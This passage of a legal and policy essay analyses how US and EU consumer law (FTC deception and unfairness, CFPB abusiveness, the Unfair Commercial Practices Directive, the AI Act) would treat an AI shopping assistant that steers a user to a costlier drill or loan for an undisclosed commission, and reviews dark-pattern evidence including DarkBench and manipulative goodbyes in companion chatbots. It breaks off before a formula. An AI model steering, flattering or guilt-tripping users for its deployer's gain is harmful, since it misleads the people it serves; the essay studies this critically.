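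Khan and Pozen also think the comparison with doctors is weak. Facebook gives people access to a network, not expert judgment, and doesn't need most of their data to do so. A client normally understands and accepts the main terms of a fiduciary relationship, but surveys suggest that over two thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests. Khan and Pozen would prefer regulation that deals directly with the platforms' business model and market power. They worry that calling the companies fiduciaries would make lawmakers complacent about both.

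The comparison with doctors is more convincing for AI assistants than it was for Facebook, because an assistant gives individual advice and needs details such as the shopper's shelves and deadline to advise well. The objection about divided loyalty still applies, though it isn't decisive, since a duty to shareholders has never entitled directors to break laws that protect customers. But a company that relies on advertising would have a permanent incentive to interpret its duty to users narrowly, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had. Charging users would reduce the conflict but might not end it, since ChatGPT's cheapest paid tier still shows ads.

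Supporters of a duty of loyalty also have to say what it requires. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) discusses whether loyalty means obeying people or acting in their best interests. If the shopper wants a professional-grade drill to put up three shelves, an obedient assistant would find one, while an assistant acting in the shopper's interests would at least mention the $89 drill first.

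### Unfair shares and impaired choices

Philosophers disagree about what makes exploitation wrong. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that people exploit others when they take an unfair share of the gains from a deal, and he used the price in a competitive market as a measure of fairness. On this view, someone can agree to a deal, benefit from it and still be exploited.

On the autonomy account, by contrast, a company exploits customers if it profits by impairing their ability to make a reflective choice of their own, whether or not the price is fair. This fits EU consumer law well, since much of it regulates how companies obtain consent and leaves the price to the market. For instance, the Consumer Rights Directive lets customers reclaim the cost of an extra that the seller added with a pre-ticked box, even if the extra was good value.

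Suppose it costs an airline $28 to provide travel insurance. Competing insurers charge $30, and the cover is worth $45 to one traveller. The airline adds it to the booking for $30 with a pre-ticked box, and the traveller pays without noticing. The traveller is $15 better off and the airline makes $2. This is exploitation on the autonomy account, because the traveller never decided to buy insurance, but not on Wertheimer's, because the airline charged the competitive price.

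Now suppose the airline leaves the box empty and explains the cover clearly, but charges $44 because no other insurer will accept a booking so late. The traveller thinks it over and buys. Both sides gain again, but the traveller gains only $1 while the airline gains $16. This sale would probably be wrong on Wertheimer's account, but it would not be wrong on the autonomy account.

Both accounts are difficult to apply. A fair price is hard to identify when a product has no close competitors, and impairing influences are hard to distinguish from others because every shop layout and every way of wording an answer influences people. A finding of exploitation also does not determine what the law should do about it. Capping the price of late insurance at $30 might lead the airline to stop offering it, which would leave the traveller without cover.

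Another test is whether a missing fact would have changed the person's choice. If the traveller would have ticked the box anyway, overlooking it made no difference. The traveller who paid $44 knew everything relevant. The airline would not be at fault in either case, but the drill assistant would be if the shopper would rather have kept the $30.

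## Choosing a legal test: deception, unfairness, abuse and EU law

Under both American and European consumer law, a missing fact can matter if it would have changed someone's choice, but the conditions differ. The drill case shows how much those conditions matter. Suppose the assistant truthfully says that the $119 model will do the job well, but doesn't mention the $89 model or the $12 commission the deployer earns on each $119 drill. The shopper sees no notice about commissions and buys the $119 drill.

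### The deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices but doesn't define them. The FTC (1983) defined them in a policy statement based on its earlier cases. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

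Omissions are difficult to judge under the deception test. The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing fact would have helped buyers. But a true statement can be deceptive if it leads people to expect something false and the company does not correct them.

Two FTC cases from the 1970s show when a seller's silence can be deceptive. In *Peacock Buick*, a dealer sold nearly new used cars without making clear how they had been used. The FTC reasoned that buyers paying close to list price will assume the car has not been used heavily, so the dealer's silence could mislead them. In *Leonard Porter*, FTC staff alleged that companies were selling unmarked craft goods in Alaska that buyers would take for Alaska Native handiwork. The FTC dismissed the complaint because the staff had no evidence that buyers assumed this.

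The drill case falls somewhere between the two. Users may assume that an assistant picks products on merit, as car buyers assume that a nearly new car has had ordinary use. Or they may have learned from years of sponsored search results not to assume this. The FTC would probably want a survey, but the survey would only have to show that the practice misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC ignores only outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

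The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone if consumers understand where they come from, so the deployer might argue that a recommendation is just an opinion. But the FTC treats expert opinions as statements of fact, because people are generally entitled to rely on experts, and it also acts against opinions that misrepresent their own basis. If the commission made the difference in favor of the $119 drill, the recommendation had a basis that the shopper couldn't see. The FTC (2016) later applied the deception test to advertisements whose format hides that they are advertisements, and a paid recommendation inside an ordinary answer looks similar.

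Materiality would be easier to prove. The FTC presumes that information about cost is material. It also takes preferences as given, so a shopper who wants an adviser that nobody is paying doesn't have to justify that preference. The FTC considers materiality and injury the same concept, because both mean that people would probably have chosen differently without the deception.

Mentioning commissions in the terms of service would probably not protect the deployer from liability. The FTC points out that many reasonable people don't read fine print, and that a company can break the law by misleading a buyer at first contact, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

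The FTC is more reluctant to bring cases about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because sellers of those products depend on repeat customers. That reasoning hardly applies to a product like a drill, because someone who buys one in ten years may never discover that a cheaper one would have been enough.

The FTC wrote its statement with advertisements in mind, and many people see the same advertisement. When a company aims at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. An assistant can word its answer differently for every user, so the natural extension is to consider how a reasonable person would react after telling the assistant the same things, including that the shelves had to be up by Saturday.

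### The unfairness test, and why Congress narrowed it

Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, even if they mislead no one. In 1964 the FTC said it considered whether a practice injured consumers, offended public policy, or was unethical. The Supreme Court quoted these three factors with apparent approval in 1972.

The FTC interpreted "public policy" broadly in the 1970s, using its unfairness power to write rules for whole industries. In 1978 its staff proposed banning television advertising aimed at young children, and in 1980 Congress responded by forbidding the agency to base that rule on unfairness. In a 2003 speech, an FTC official called the agency's earlier use of public policy a misuse of its power.

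The FTC (1980) tried to calm Congress with a letter, signed by all five commissioners, that made consumer injury the main criterion for unfairness and promised not to rely on unethical conduct alone. Congress wrote the core of this policy into the statute in 1994. The U.S. Code now bars the FTC from declaring a practice unfair unless it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence but not as the primary basis for its decision.

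Substantial injury usually means lost money. Hurt feelings and offended tastes don't ordinarily qualify, and neither do trivial or speculative harms. But a small harm to many people can be substantial, according to the FTC's letter. If 100,000 shoppers each overpaid by $30, they would lose $3 million in total.

The benefits are harder to count, because the commission may help to pay for a free assistant. Suppose 1,000 shoppers follow the recommendation, and 400 of them would have bought the $89 drill if they had known about it. Those 400 lose $12,000 in total. The deployer would have earned its commission on the other 600 sales anyway, so its silence brings in only 400 × $12, or $4,800. That money counts as a benefit to consumers only to the extent that it pays for a better service, and the improvements would have to be worth at least $12,000 to users to offset the loss. The FTC also considers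 the cost of a remedy, but adding a line of text about the commission would cost almost nothing.

The case would probably fail on avoidability. The FTC expects consumers to compare the alternatives for themselves. It intervenes when a seller creates an obstacle to free choice or takes advantage of one, for example by withholding critical price information. In one old case, repairmen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers bought parts or services. The FTC also required sellers of home insulation to publish a standard performance figure, because buyers otherwise had no common measure for comparing products. Here, the price of the $89 drill is public, and the shopper could have found it in ten seconds.

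The shopper's best reply is that they made the comparison by asking the assistant. The FTC gives this some support in its letter, where it accepts that consumers can in theory avoid nearly any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but that such precautions may be too expensive to be practical. A ten-second search, however, is much easier than hiring an expert. The shopper's argument would be stronger for a repair or an insurance policy, where a second search would tell the user little.

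After 1994 the FTC was free to use its narrower unfairness power, but it brought almost no unfairness cases for the rest of the decade, according to the same 2003 speech. The legal scholar Herrine describes how officials of both parties treated informed choice as the purpose of consumer protection for four decades. More recently, some regulators began to justify their actions by other values, such as privacy and the protection of vulnerable people. A shopper who knows about the commission and both prices has little to complain about under the older view, but using the Saturday deadline to sell that shopper a more expensive drill might still be objectionable under the newer one.

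### The abusiveness test

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, lenders sold mortgages that many borrowers could not repay and then passed the risk to investors. Sheila Bair, who chaired the federal agency that insures bank deposits, told Congress in 2007 that unfairness could be a restrictive standard and suggested adding the word "abusive". Congress added it in 2010, but only for consumer financial products.

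The definition is in the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024). A practice can be abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. It can also be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using the product
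- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

The abusiveness test is the closest that American law comes to defining informational exploitation. The CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* says that an enforcer doesn't have to prove substantial injury. Under the statement, the consumer's misunderstanding need not be reasonable or caused by the company, and a practice can be abusive even if most other customers understood. A small advantage can be enough if it is unreasonable.

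The CFPB also suggested ways to recognise an unreasonable advantage. One is to consider whether the company would have received the same benefit if customers had understood the product, had real alternatives or had not relied on the company. In one of the bureau's examples, Regions Bank charged overdraft fees on purchases that customers had enough money to cover when they made them. Many customers didn't understand the bank's complicated way of processing transactions, and it collected at least $141 million in such fees. Customers who understood the process could have avoided some of those fees, so part of the bank's income depended on other customers' confusion. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example is similar, because the hotel profits from guests who don't anticipate its extra charges.

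The reliance provision is a better fit for cases involving advisers. The CFPB accused SettleIT, a debt-settlement company, of telling customers that it worked only for them while giving priority to debts owed to its affiliates. Such customers may not realize whom the adviser is serving, even if they understand every fee they pay.

The drill is outside the law because it isn't a financial product. But suppose the shopper asks for a loan, and the assistant recommends one that costs $119 over a year when an equally suitable one costs $89. The shopper knows the loan costs $119, so it is hard to argue they misunderstand its cost. It is easier to argue that they relied on the assistant, especially if it asked about their income and debts before choosing.

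The CFPB considered nearly this situation in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024), which covered comparison-shopping websites, apps and chatbots. It concluded that operators could break the law by steering people who reasonably relied on them toward products that paid the operator more. One example was a tool that collects a user's preferences, perhaps through a chatbot, and then presents a "match" chosen for the operator's benefit. The circular did not address clearly separate banner ads, and the bureau was less worried about operators that accept payments but ignore them when ranking products.

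The circular applied to an operator only if the operator counted as a provider of financial products or services, for example by brokering credit or giving financial advice. The operator of a general-purpose assistant might qualify if the assistant sends users to particular lenders for a fee, but might not if it only answers an occasional question about interest rates.

Neither document is in force. The CFPB withdrew both, along with dozens of others, in a Federal Register (2025) notice on 12 May. The bureau explained that it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance costs, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it saw no strong reason to protect people who had relied on non-binding guidance. It added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, treats the withdrawal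 as a major rule, which normally cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it. Congress received it in October, five months after the withdrawal's stated effective date. The bureau told the auditors that it had not analysed the costs and benefits or asked for public comments.

The withdrawal did not change the statute, and state attorneys general can still enforce it. A state could make the same argument about the loan without citing the circular. But the withdrawal shows how unstable the interpretation of "unreasonable" is. The CFPB issued a policy on abusiveness in 2020, rescinded it in 2021, issued a different one in 2023 and withdrew that in 2025. Anyone who builds a test for AI models on the statute will have to decide what the word means, and should not expect the bureau's interpretation to last.

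### The EU directive on unfair commercial practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to nearly all goods and services that businesses sell to consumers, including loans. It has a general ban on unfair practices, specific bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and a blacklist of practices that are always unfair.

Under the general ban, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An assistant's influence on a shopper therefore counts as material distortion only if it makes the shopper's choice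 less informed and changes that choice, or is likely to do both.

The drill case is mainly about misleading omissions. A trader must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if leaving it out is likely to change that decision. The directive expressly covers a failure to reveal the commercial intent of a practice when the context doesn't make it obvious. The undisclosed commission fits this well, but the price of the $89 drill fits less well because traders don't generally have to advertise cheaper alternatives.

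The blacklist may make the case simpler still, because an enforcer who relies on it doesn't need to show that the practice changed anybody's decision. Since 2022 it has included search results that conceal paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. Lawmakers explained that an increased commission can count as such a payment if it leads to a higher ranking, but an ordinary commission with no effect on ranking does not. The directive's definition of ranking applies whatever technology presents the products. It is less certain whether a single recommendation in a chatbot's answer counts as a search result, but there is a good argument that it does when the user has asked the chatbot to find a product.

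Aggressive practices include undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Although this definition includes the word "exploiting", it doesn't cover the drill assistant, which applied no pressure. The assistant would come closer if it used the Saturday deadline to insist that the shopper decide immediately. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The shopper's unfinished shelves are not that serious, though a death in the family might be.

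### The average consumer after Compass Banca

The directive usually measures a practice against the average consumer, whom the EU's Court of Justice describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The standard becomes the average member of a particular group if the trader could foresee that the practice would distort only that group's behaviour, and if the group is clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. People who believe whatever a chatbot tells them might count as credulous, but an enforcer would have to show that they were an identifiable group.

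In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court considered how rational the average consumer is. An Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, found this practice aggressive and fined the bank. One concern was that the way the bank presented the two products could lead customers to think they had to take the insurance to get the loan, an effect known as framing.

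The Court accepted that even an average consumer can have cognitive biases, but held that selling the two products together is not always aggressive, or even unfair. An enforcer has to show that, in the particular situation, the bias was likely to distort a reasonably careful consumer's behaviour. The Court also held that an authority that finds the practice unfair may require a pause between signing the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

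A deployer can't defend itself by claiming that the average shopper would calmly discount an assistant's advice. But to win, a regulator needs more than research showing that people trust confident answers. It needs evidence about the particular assistant and kind of purchase, perhaps from an experiment in which only some shoppers are told about the commission.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

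The EU's AI Act contains two bans that sound more directly relevant. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it has the same harm requirement.

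Most of the ban's wording about informed decisions resembles that of the 2005 directive. The main difference is the harm threshold, which excludes the drill case. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, financial harm can be significant, and an assistant that talked a heavily indebted user into a ruinous loan could plausibly meet the threshold. A loss of $30 almost certainly wouldn't. Adding up the losses of 100,000 shoppers, as the FTC can under its unfairness test, would be hard to justify here because the ban concerns significant harm to a person or group, and scale is only one of several factors in the guidelines.

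The lawmakers also stated in the AI Act's preamble that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The act therefore prohibits only the worst manipulation and leaves everyday commercial steering to consumer law. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which bans manipulative design on online platforms, likewise does not apply to practices already covered by the 2005 directive.

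### Is every digital consumer vulnerable?

Some scholars think the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers no longer makes sense online. In *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a study for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Natali Helberger and colleagues argued that "digital asymmetry" makes practically every consumer vulnerable. A company that controls a digital environment not only knows more than its users but can also observe each one, find out what influences them, and adjust what they see. Someone who is careful in a shop may be easy to influence at midnight, with a deadline, in a conversation that adapts to them. They therefore proposed that companies bear more of the burden of proving that their practices are fair.

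This argument applies better to AI assistants than to most websites. The shopper has told the assistant what the purchase is for and when it is needed, sees one answer instead of a range of products, and can't compare that answer with what other people get. The deployer also holds the instructions and logs that would show whether the commission influenced the answer, so it could disprove steering far more easily than the shopper could prove it.

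But if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer singles out people who need extra protection, such as a user with dementia. An asymmetry also exists even when the assistant uses the deadline helpfully, to find an $89 drill that is in stock. Shifting the burden of proof makes sense as a way to get evidence, but it doesn't define what the company would have to disprove.

The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could change some of these rules. Its review of existing consumer law, published in October 2024, estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. Between July and October 2025, the Commission consulted the public on issues including manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and influencer marketing. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would become law only after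 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, which often takes more than a year. For now, enforcers have to rely on the 2005 directive.

### The drill case under each test

The table gives the likely result of each test and the element that decides it. The loan costs $119, while an equally suitable loan costs $89.

| Test | Deciding element | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
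| US deception | Whether a significant minority of reasonable users think the advice is impartial | Violation, if a survey or other evidence shows that they do |
| US unfairness | Whether the shopper could reasonably have avoided the loss | No violation, since the other price was easy to find |
| US abusiveness, drill | Whether the product is financial | Law does not apply |
| US abusiveness, loan | Whether the user reasonably relied on the assistant to act in their interests | Violation, if the deployer counts as a financial provider |
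| EU misleading omission | Whether the commercial intent was hidden and hiding it was likely to change the decision | Probably a violation |
| EU undue influence | Whether the assistant applied pressure | No violation |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Whether the harm is significant | No violation |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Whether the assistant exploited a listed vulnerability, and whether the harm is significant | No violation |

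Suppose the assistant had added, beside its recommendation, that the deployer earns $12 if the shopper buys this drill. The American deception case and the European omission case would probably both fail. The loan case might still succeed despite a similar notice, because someone who has just described their debts to an assistant may keep relying on it after reading about a commission, much as patients keep trusting a doctor who mentions a link to a drug company. The notice would make that reliance less reasonable, but the deployer could still profit from it.

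For testing AI models, the abusiveness test best describes the wrong, because it focuses on what the company gained from the user's ignorance or trust. The deception test and the EU directive have a more practical standard of proof, which is whether the missing fact would probably have changed the choice. A researcher can check that by telling some people the fact and comparing what they buy with what others buy. The unfairness test is too lenient toward the drill assistant, but avoidability is still worth measuring separately, because omitting a price printed on the same screen is less serious than omitting one that nobody else could have told the user.

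## How regulators prove that a dark pattern misled people

Regulators and researchers have already had to show what people would have chosen under fairer conditions, mostly in cases about dark patterns. A dark pattern is a design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make, by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, uses a common list of five kinds:

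- Nagging: an app keeps asking to send notifications after the user has said no.
- Obstruction: a service takes one click to join and a phone call to leave.
- Sneaking: a shop reveals its delivery fee only on the payment page.
- Interface interference: a countdown timer suggests that an offer is about to end when it isn't.
- Forced action: Facebook asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts, then used the numbers to target advertising.

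Sneaking is the dark pattern closest to informational exploitation, because it works only while the buyer doesn't know about the hidden fee. A false timer also depends on a mistaken belief. Nagging and obstruction can work on people who know everything relevant, such as a subscriber who knows what the service costs but gives up halfway through cancelling.

Dark patterns are easy to find if the definition is broad enough. Dickinson describes a 2020 study that found them in 95% of 240 popular apps, but it counted any design that seemed to benefit the app instead of the user. That could include an ordinary advertisement in a free app, which the US deception test would normally allow. A survey of 11,000 shopping sites came closer to that test. On 140 of them, the researchers found countdown timers that ran out while the offer stayed open. Anybody can prove such a timer false by waiting for it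 to finish, but most designs are harder to check.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under the article, the European Commission may issue guidance on how this applies to particular practices, including giving one option more prominence, asking again after users have already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

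The ban does not apply to practices covered by the 2005 directive or by EU data protection law, which together cover most dark patterns in shops and cookie banners. It also exempts most small firms and applies only to online platforms, which are roughly services that store what users post and spread it to the public. That definition includes marketplaces and social networks, but probably not an assistant that recommends a drill to one person in a private conversation.

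In December 2025 the Commission used the article against a design outside ordinary selling. It fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X sold blue check marks for "verified" accounts without meaningfully checking who was behind them.

### Comparing a design with a neutral one

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) provided the first public evidence of how well dark patterns work. Luguri and Strahilevitz told a representative sample of Americans that they were now enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and randomly varied what each person had to do to decline it.

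The control group could accept or decline. In the mild group, the screen recommended accepting and offered "other options" instead of a plain refusal. People who still tried to decline had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive group also saw several screens about the dangers of identity theft, with a timer that kept people from skipping ahead, and a confusingly worded final question.

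In the control group, 11.3% of people kept the plan. The mild patterns raised this to 25.8% and the aggressive ones to 41.9%. Out of every 1,000 people shown the mild patterns, about 258 kept the plan. Of these, 113 would have kept it even if refusing had been easy, and the other 145 kept it because of the design.

Those figures would mean little without the control group. An acceptance rate of 25.8% could come from a manipulative screen or from a plan that a quarter of people want. Asking customers afterwards is unreliable, since some won't know what influenced them and others will blame the screen for a purchase they regret. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the design, so a large difference between them must come from the design. A regulator can't tell from this which 145 people changed their minds, but doesn't need to know that to show that the design was likely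 to change decisions.

Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns. The aggressive patterns angered many participants but the mild ones did not, and Luguri and Strahilevitz infer that companies can profit from mild patterns without losing much goodwill. Changing the plan's monthly price had little effect on how many people kept it, which suggests that many were not weighing the cost. A second experiment tested techniques individually. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective.

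Luguri and Strahilevitz also propose treating a design as suspect if it more than doubles the acceptance rate. Above that threshold, over half of the people who accept do so because of the design, so any one of them was more likely than not influenced by it. The mild patterns exceed the threshold, at 2.3 times the control rate. But a ratio is an odd measure of harm because it doesn't show how many decisions a design changed. A design that raised acceptance from 60% to 90% would pass, although it changed 300 decisions in every 1,000. One that raised acceptance from 1% to 3% would fail, although it changed only 20.

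The comparison also depends on what counts as neutral. Even the control group was told it was already enrolled, which may have persuaded some people to stay. A higher acceptance rate does not always mean that people are worse off, because a clearer explanation of a good plan would raise it too. Companies face the same ambiguity when they test two designs and keep the one that sells more. Dickinson points out that swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons on a mailing-list form could increase sign-ups merely by confusing people. A company could therefore adopt a deceptive design without anyone intending to deceive, much as a pricing algorithm can learn to charge more to customers who overrate a product.

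UChicago Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people signed up for a mock video-streaming service. Highlighted "accept" buttons, extra steps and repeated requests were all effective at getting permission to collect data. Some sceptics argue that consumers who care about privacy will protect themselves, as Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues note in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* The experiment weakens that argument somewhat, although people may take less care with a mock service than with a real one.

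### FTC v. Amazon

Regulators can rarely run experiments on a company's website, but the company may already have done something similar. The FTC's case against Amazon, for example, relied heavily on what Amazon had learned about its customers.

Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and video streaming, cost $139 a year or $14.99 a month at the time of the case. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleged that Amazon had tricked millions of people into joining. On the way to checkout, shoppers who weren't members met a page with a large orange button labeled something like "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it enrolled them in Prime. To refuse, they had to find a much less prominent link, which in one version read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

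Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the complaint, as Courthouse News reported, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and 15 options, compared with one or two clicks to join.

Amazon's internal evidence included a 2019 survey in which some customers who cancelled said they had never meant to join, and a 2020 estimate of how many subscribers did not know they had Prime. The public version of the complaint blacks out the numbers from both. A 2019 memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a problem. In late 2020, Amazon's designers and researchers wrote that the company used techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". The FTC also alleged that executives reversed changes that would have reduced accidental sign-ups. It highlighted a draft memo that rejected a clearer enrolment process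 because it would cause a "shock" to business performance.

That last memo may be the most informative, since in it Amazon effectively predicted what a neutral design would do. If Amazon would lose many subscribers by making the page clearer, then many subscriptions probably depended on its being unclear. There are other possible explanations, such as that a longer page might also put off people who would have been glad to join. The survey has a different weakness, because people who regret a subscription may say they never wanted it. But it would take some effort to explain away the memo, the survey, and the designers' own description of what they were doing.

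No court ruled on most of this. The FTC sued Amazon under Section 5 and the 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose all material terms before taking billing information, to get customers' express informed consent, and to give them a simple way to stop the charges. On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement by collecting billing information too early. He only had to establish what appeared on the screen and in what order, not whether anyone was misled.

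Chun left the rest of Amazon's conduct to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the trial began on 22 September and the parties settled on its fourth day. Amazon said that it and its executives had always followed the law. So the case is good evidence of what an investigation can find, but it did not establish that the orange button was deceptive.

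Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The settlement also required a clear button for declining Prime, sign-up buttons that name Prime, the price and renewal terms on the sign-up page, and a cancellation process that is not difficult or time-consuming.

Paying the refunds required deciding which subscribers had joined by accident. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) used subscribers' behaviour as a proxy. People who had joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period after joining would automatically get their fees back, up to $51. Those who had used up to ten could file a claim stating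 that they had joined unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel.

Someone who pays for free delivery and hardly uses it may well not know they have it. But the rule also refunds people who joined knowingly and then bought very little, and it excludes people who never noticed joining but had 20 parcels delivered quickly, although they at least got something for their money.

### From a suspicious design to a provable violation

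Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine people who work in or alongside EU enforcement, six of them at consumer or data protection agencies. They wanted to know whether software that automatically detects dark patterns would help regulators, as academics often claim.

Most of the interviewees cared about legal violations and did not find dark patterns a very useful category. Their work typically starts with a sweep of many websites, from which they select a few to investigate. Software is useful at that stage, because false alarms do little harm, but it is much less useful for establishing a violation. A program can record that a shop claims to have only two drills left, but checking whether the claim is true requires the shop's stock records. To get such records, agencies may have to send formal requests or carry out surprise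 inspections.

The evidence also has to survive a challenge in court. Interviewees wanted a traceable record of how they had obtained each item, including time-stamped screenshots or recordings. They also wanted software whose workings outsiders could inspect. Rossi and Parkin reviewed academic detection tools and found that the tools' data usually lacked timestamps. Only a few tools linked designs to specific legal violations, and those dealt with cookie banners. Interviewees also pointed to a lack of clear precedents, which Rossi and Parkin consider especially serious under new laws such as the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

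Interviewees had differing views on language models. At one agency, a model found more possible dark patterns than the staff had. The staff rejected some of its findings, but many were worth following up. Other interviewees worried about invented results and whether courts would accept the output. No interviewee thought that legal proceedings could rest on automated tools alone. One official remarked that regulators couldn't fine 30,000 businesses in 100 years, so detecting more dark patterns might not lead to many more cases.

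Nine people, recruited partly through personal contacts, can't represent every agency. But their account is consistent with the Amazon case, where the FTC needed internal documents to support what anyone could see on the screen. Some interviewees also expected companies to move their deceptions from the visible page to their own servers as scanning improves. With an AI assistant, much of the relevant evidence is on the company's servers from the start. A recommendation for the $119 drill looks the same whether or not a commission influenced it, so a scanner that reads only the answer can't detect the influence.

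### Dark patterns in conversation

In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea of dark patterns to chatbots. They wrote 660 prompts, 110 for each of six categories, and sent them to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Other language models then judged whether each answer contained the pattern. The categories involve hidden information to very different degrees:

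| Category | What counts | How it could work on the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | Hidden information about the model's leanings |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewording or summarising it | Hidden information about what has changed |
| User retention | Acting as a friend to keep the user engaged | Attachment |
| Anthropomorphism | Claiming human feelings or experiences | Attachment, based on a false belief |
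| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user uncritically | Mainly flattery, though it may also hide contrary facts |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading content | Usually neither |

Overall, 48% of the answers contained the pattern their prompt tested for, and the rate ranged from about 30% to 61% across models. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

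DarkBench is closer to the app survey that found dark patterns in 95% of apps than to Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. It records whether an answer has a certain feature, not whether the answer changed what anybody did. A summary that softens an author's argument counts as sneaking even if nobody gains from the change, so the 79% is not a rate of exploitation. Brand bias is the most relevant category here because it has an obvious beneficiary. But a model that recommends its developer's product may be giving good advice, and DarkBench has no neutral baseline for distinguishing good advice from exploitation.

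*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) measured an effect on people. It examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. More than a third of the replies used some tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some made users feel guilty, some hinted at something they would miss, and some ignored the goodbye. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so it is possible to build a companion without them.

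In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app. Most of the tactics rely on pressure, which would work even on a user who knew exactly how the app made money. The exception is the hint that the companion has something more to tell, which works only because the user can't know whether it is worth hearing.

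In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate the companion app Replika, alleging that its marketing was deceptive and its design encouraged emotional dependence. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from user engagement. Through these orders, the agency can ask for the sort of internal evidence it used against Amazon without accusing the companies of breaking the law.

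## Writing a definition of exploitation that can be measured

Comparing informed buyers with uninformed ones produces numbers, but somebody still has to decide which numbers amount to exploitation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a formal rule for groups of AI agents. An agent exploits an information asymmetry if it does better by acting on privileged information while the other agents, or the group as a whole, do worse. Their formula is:

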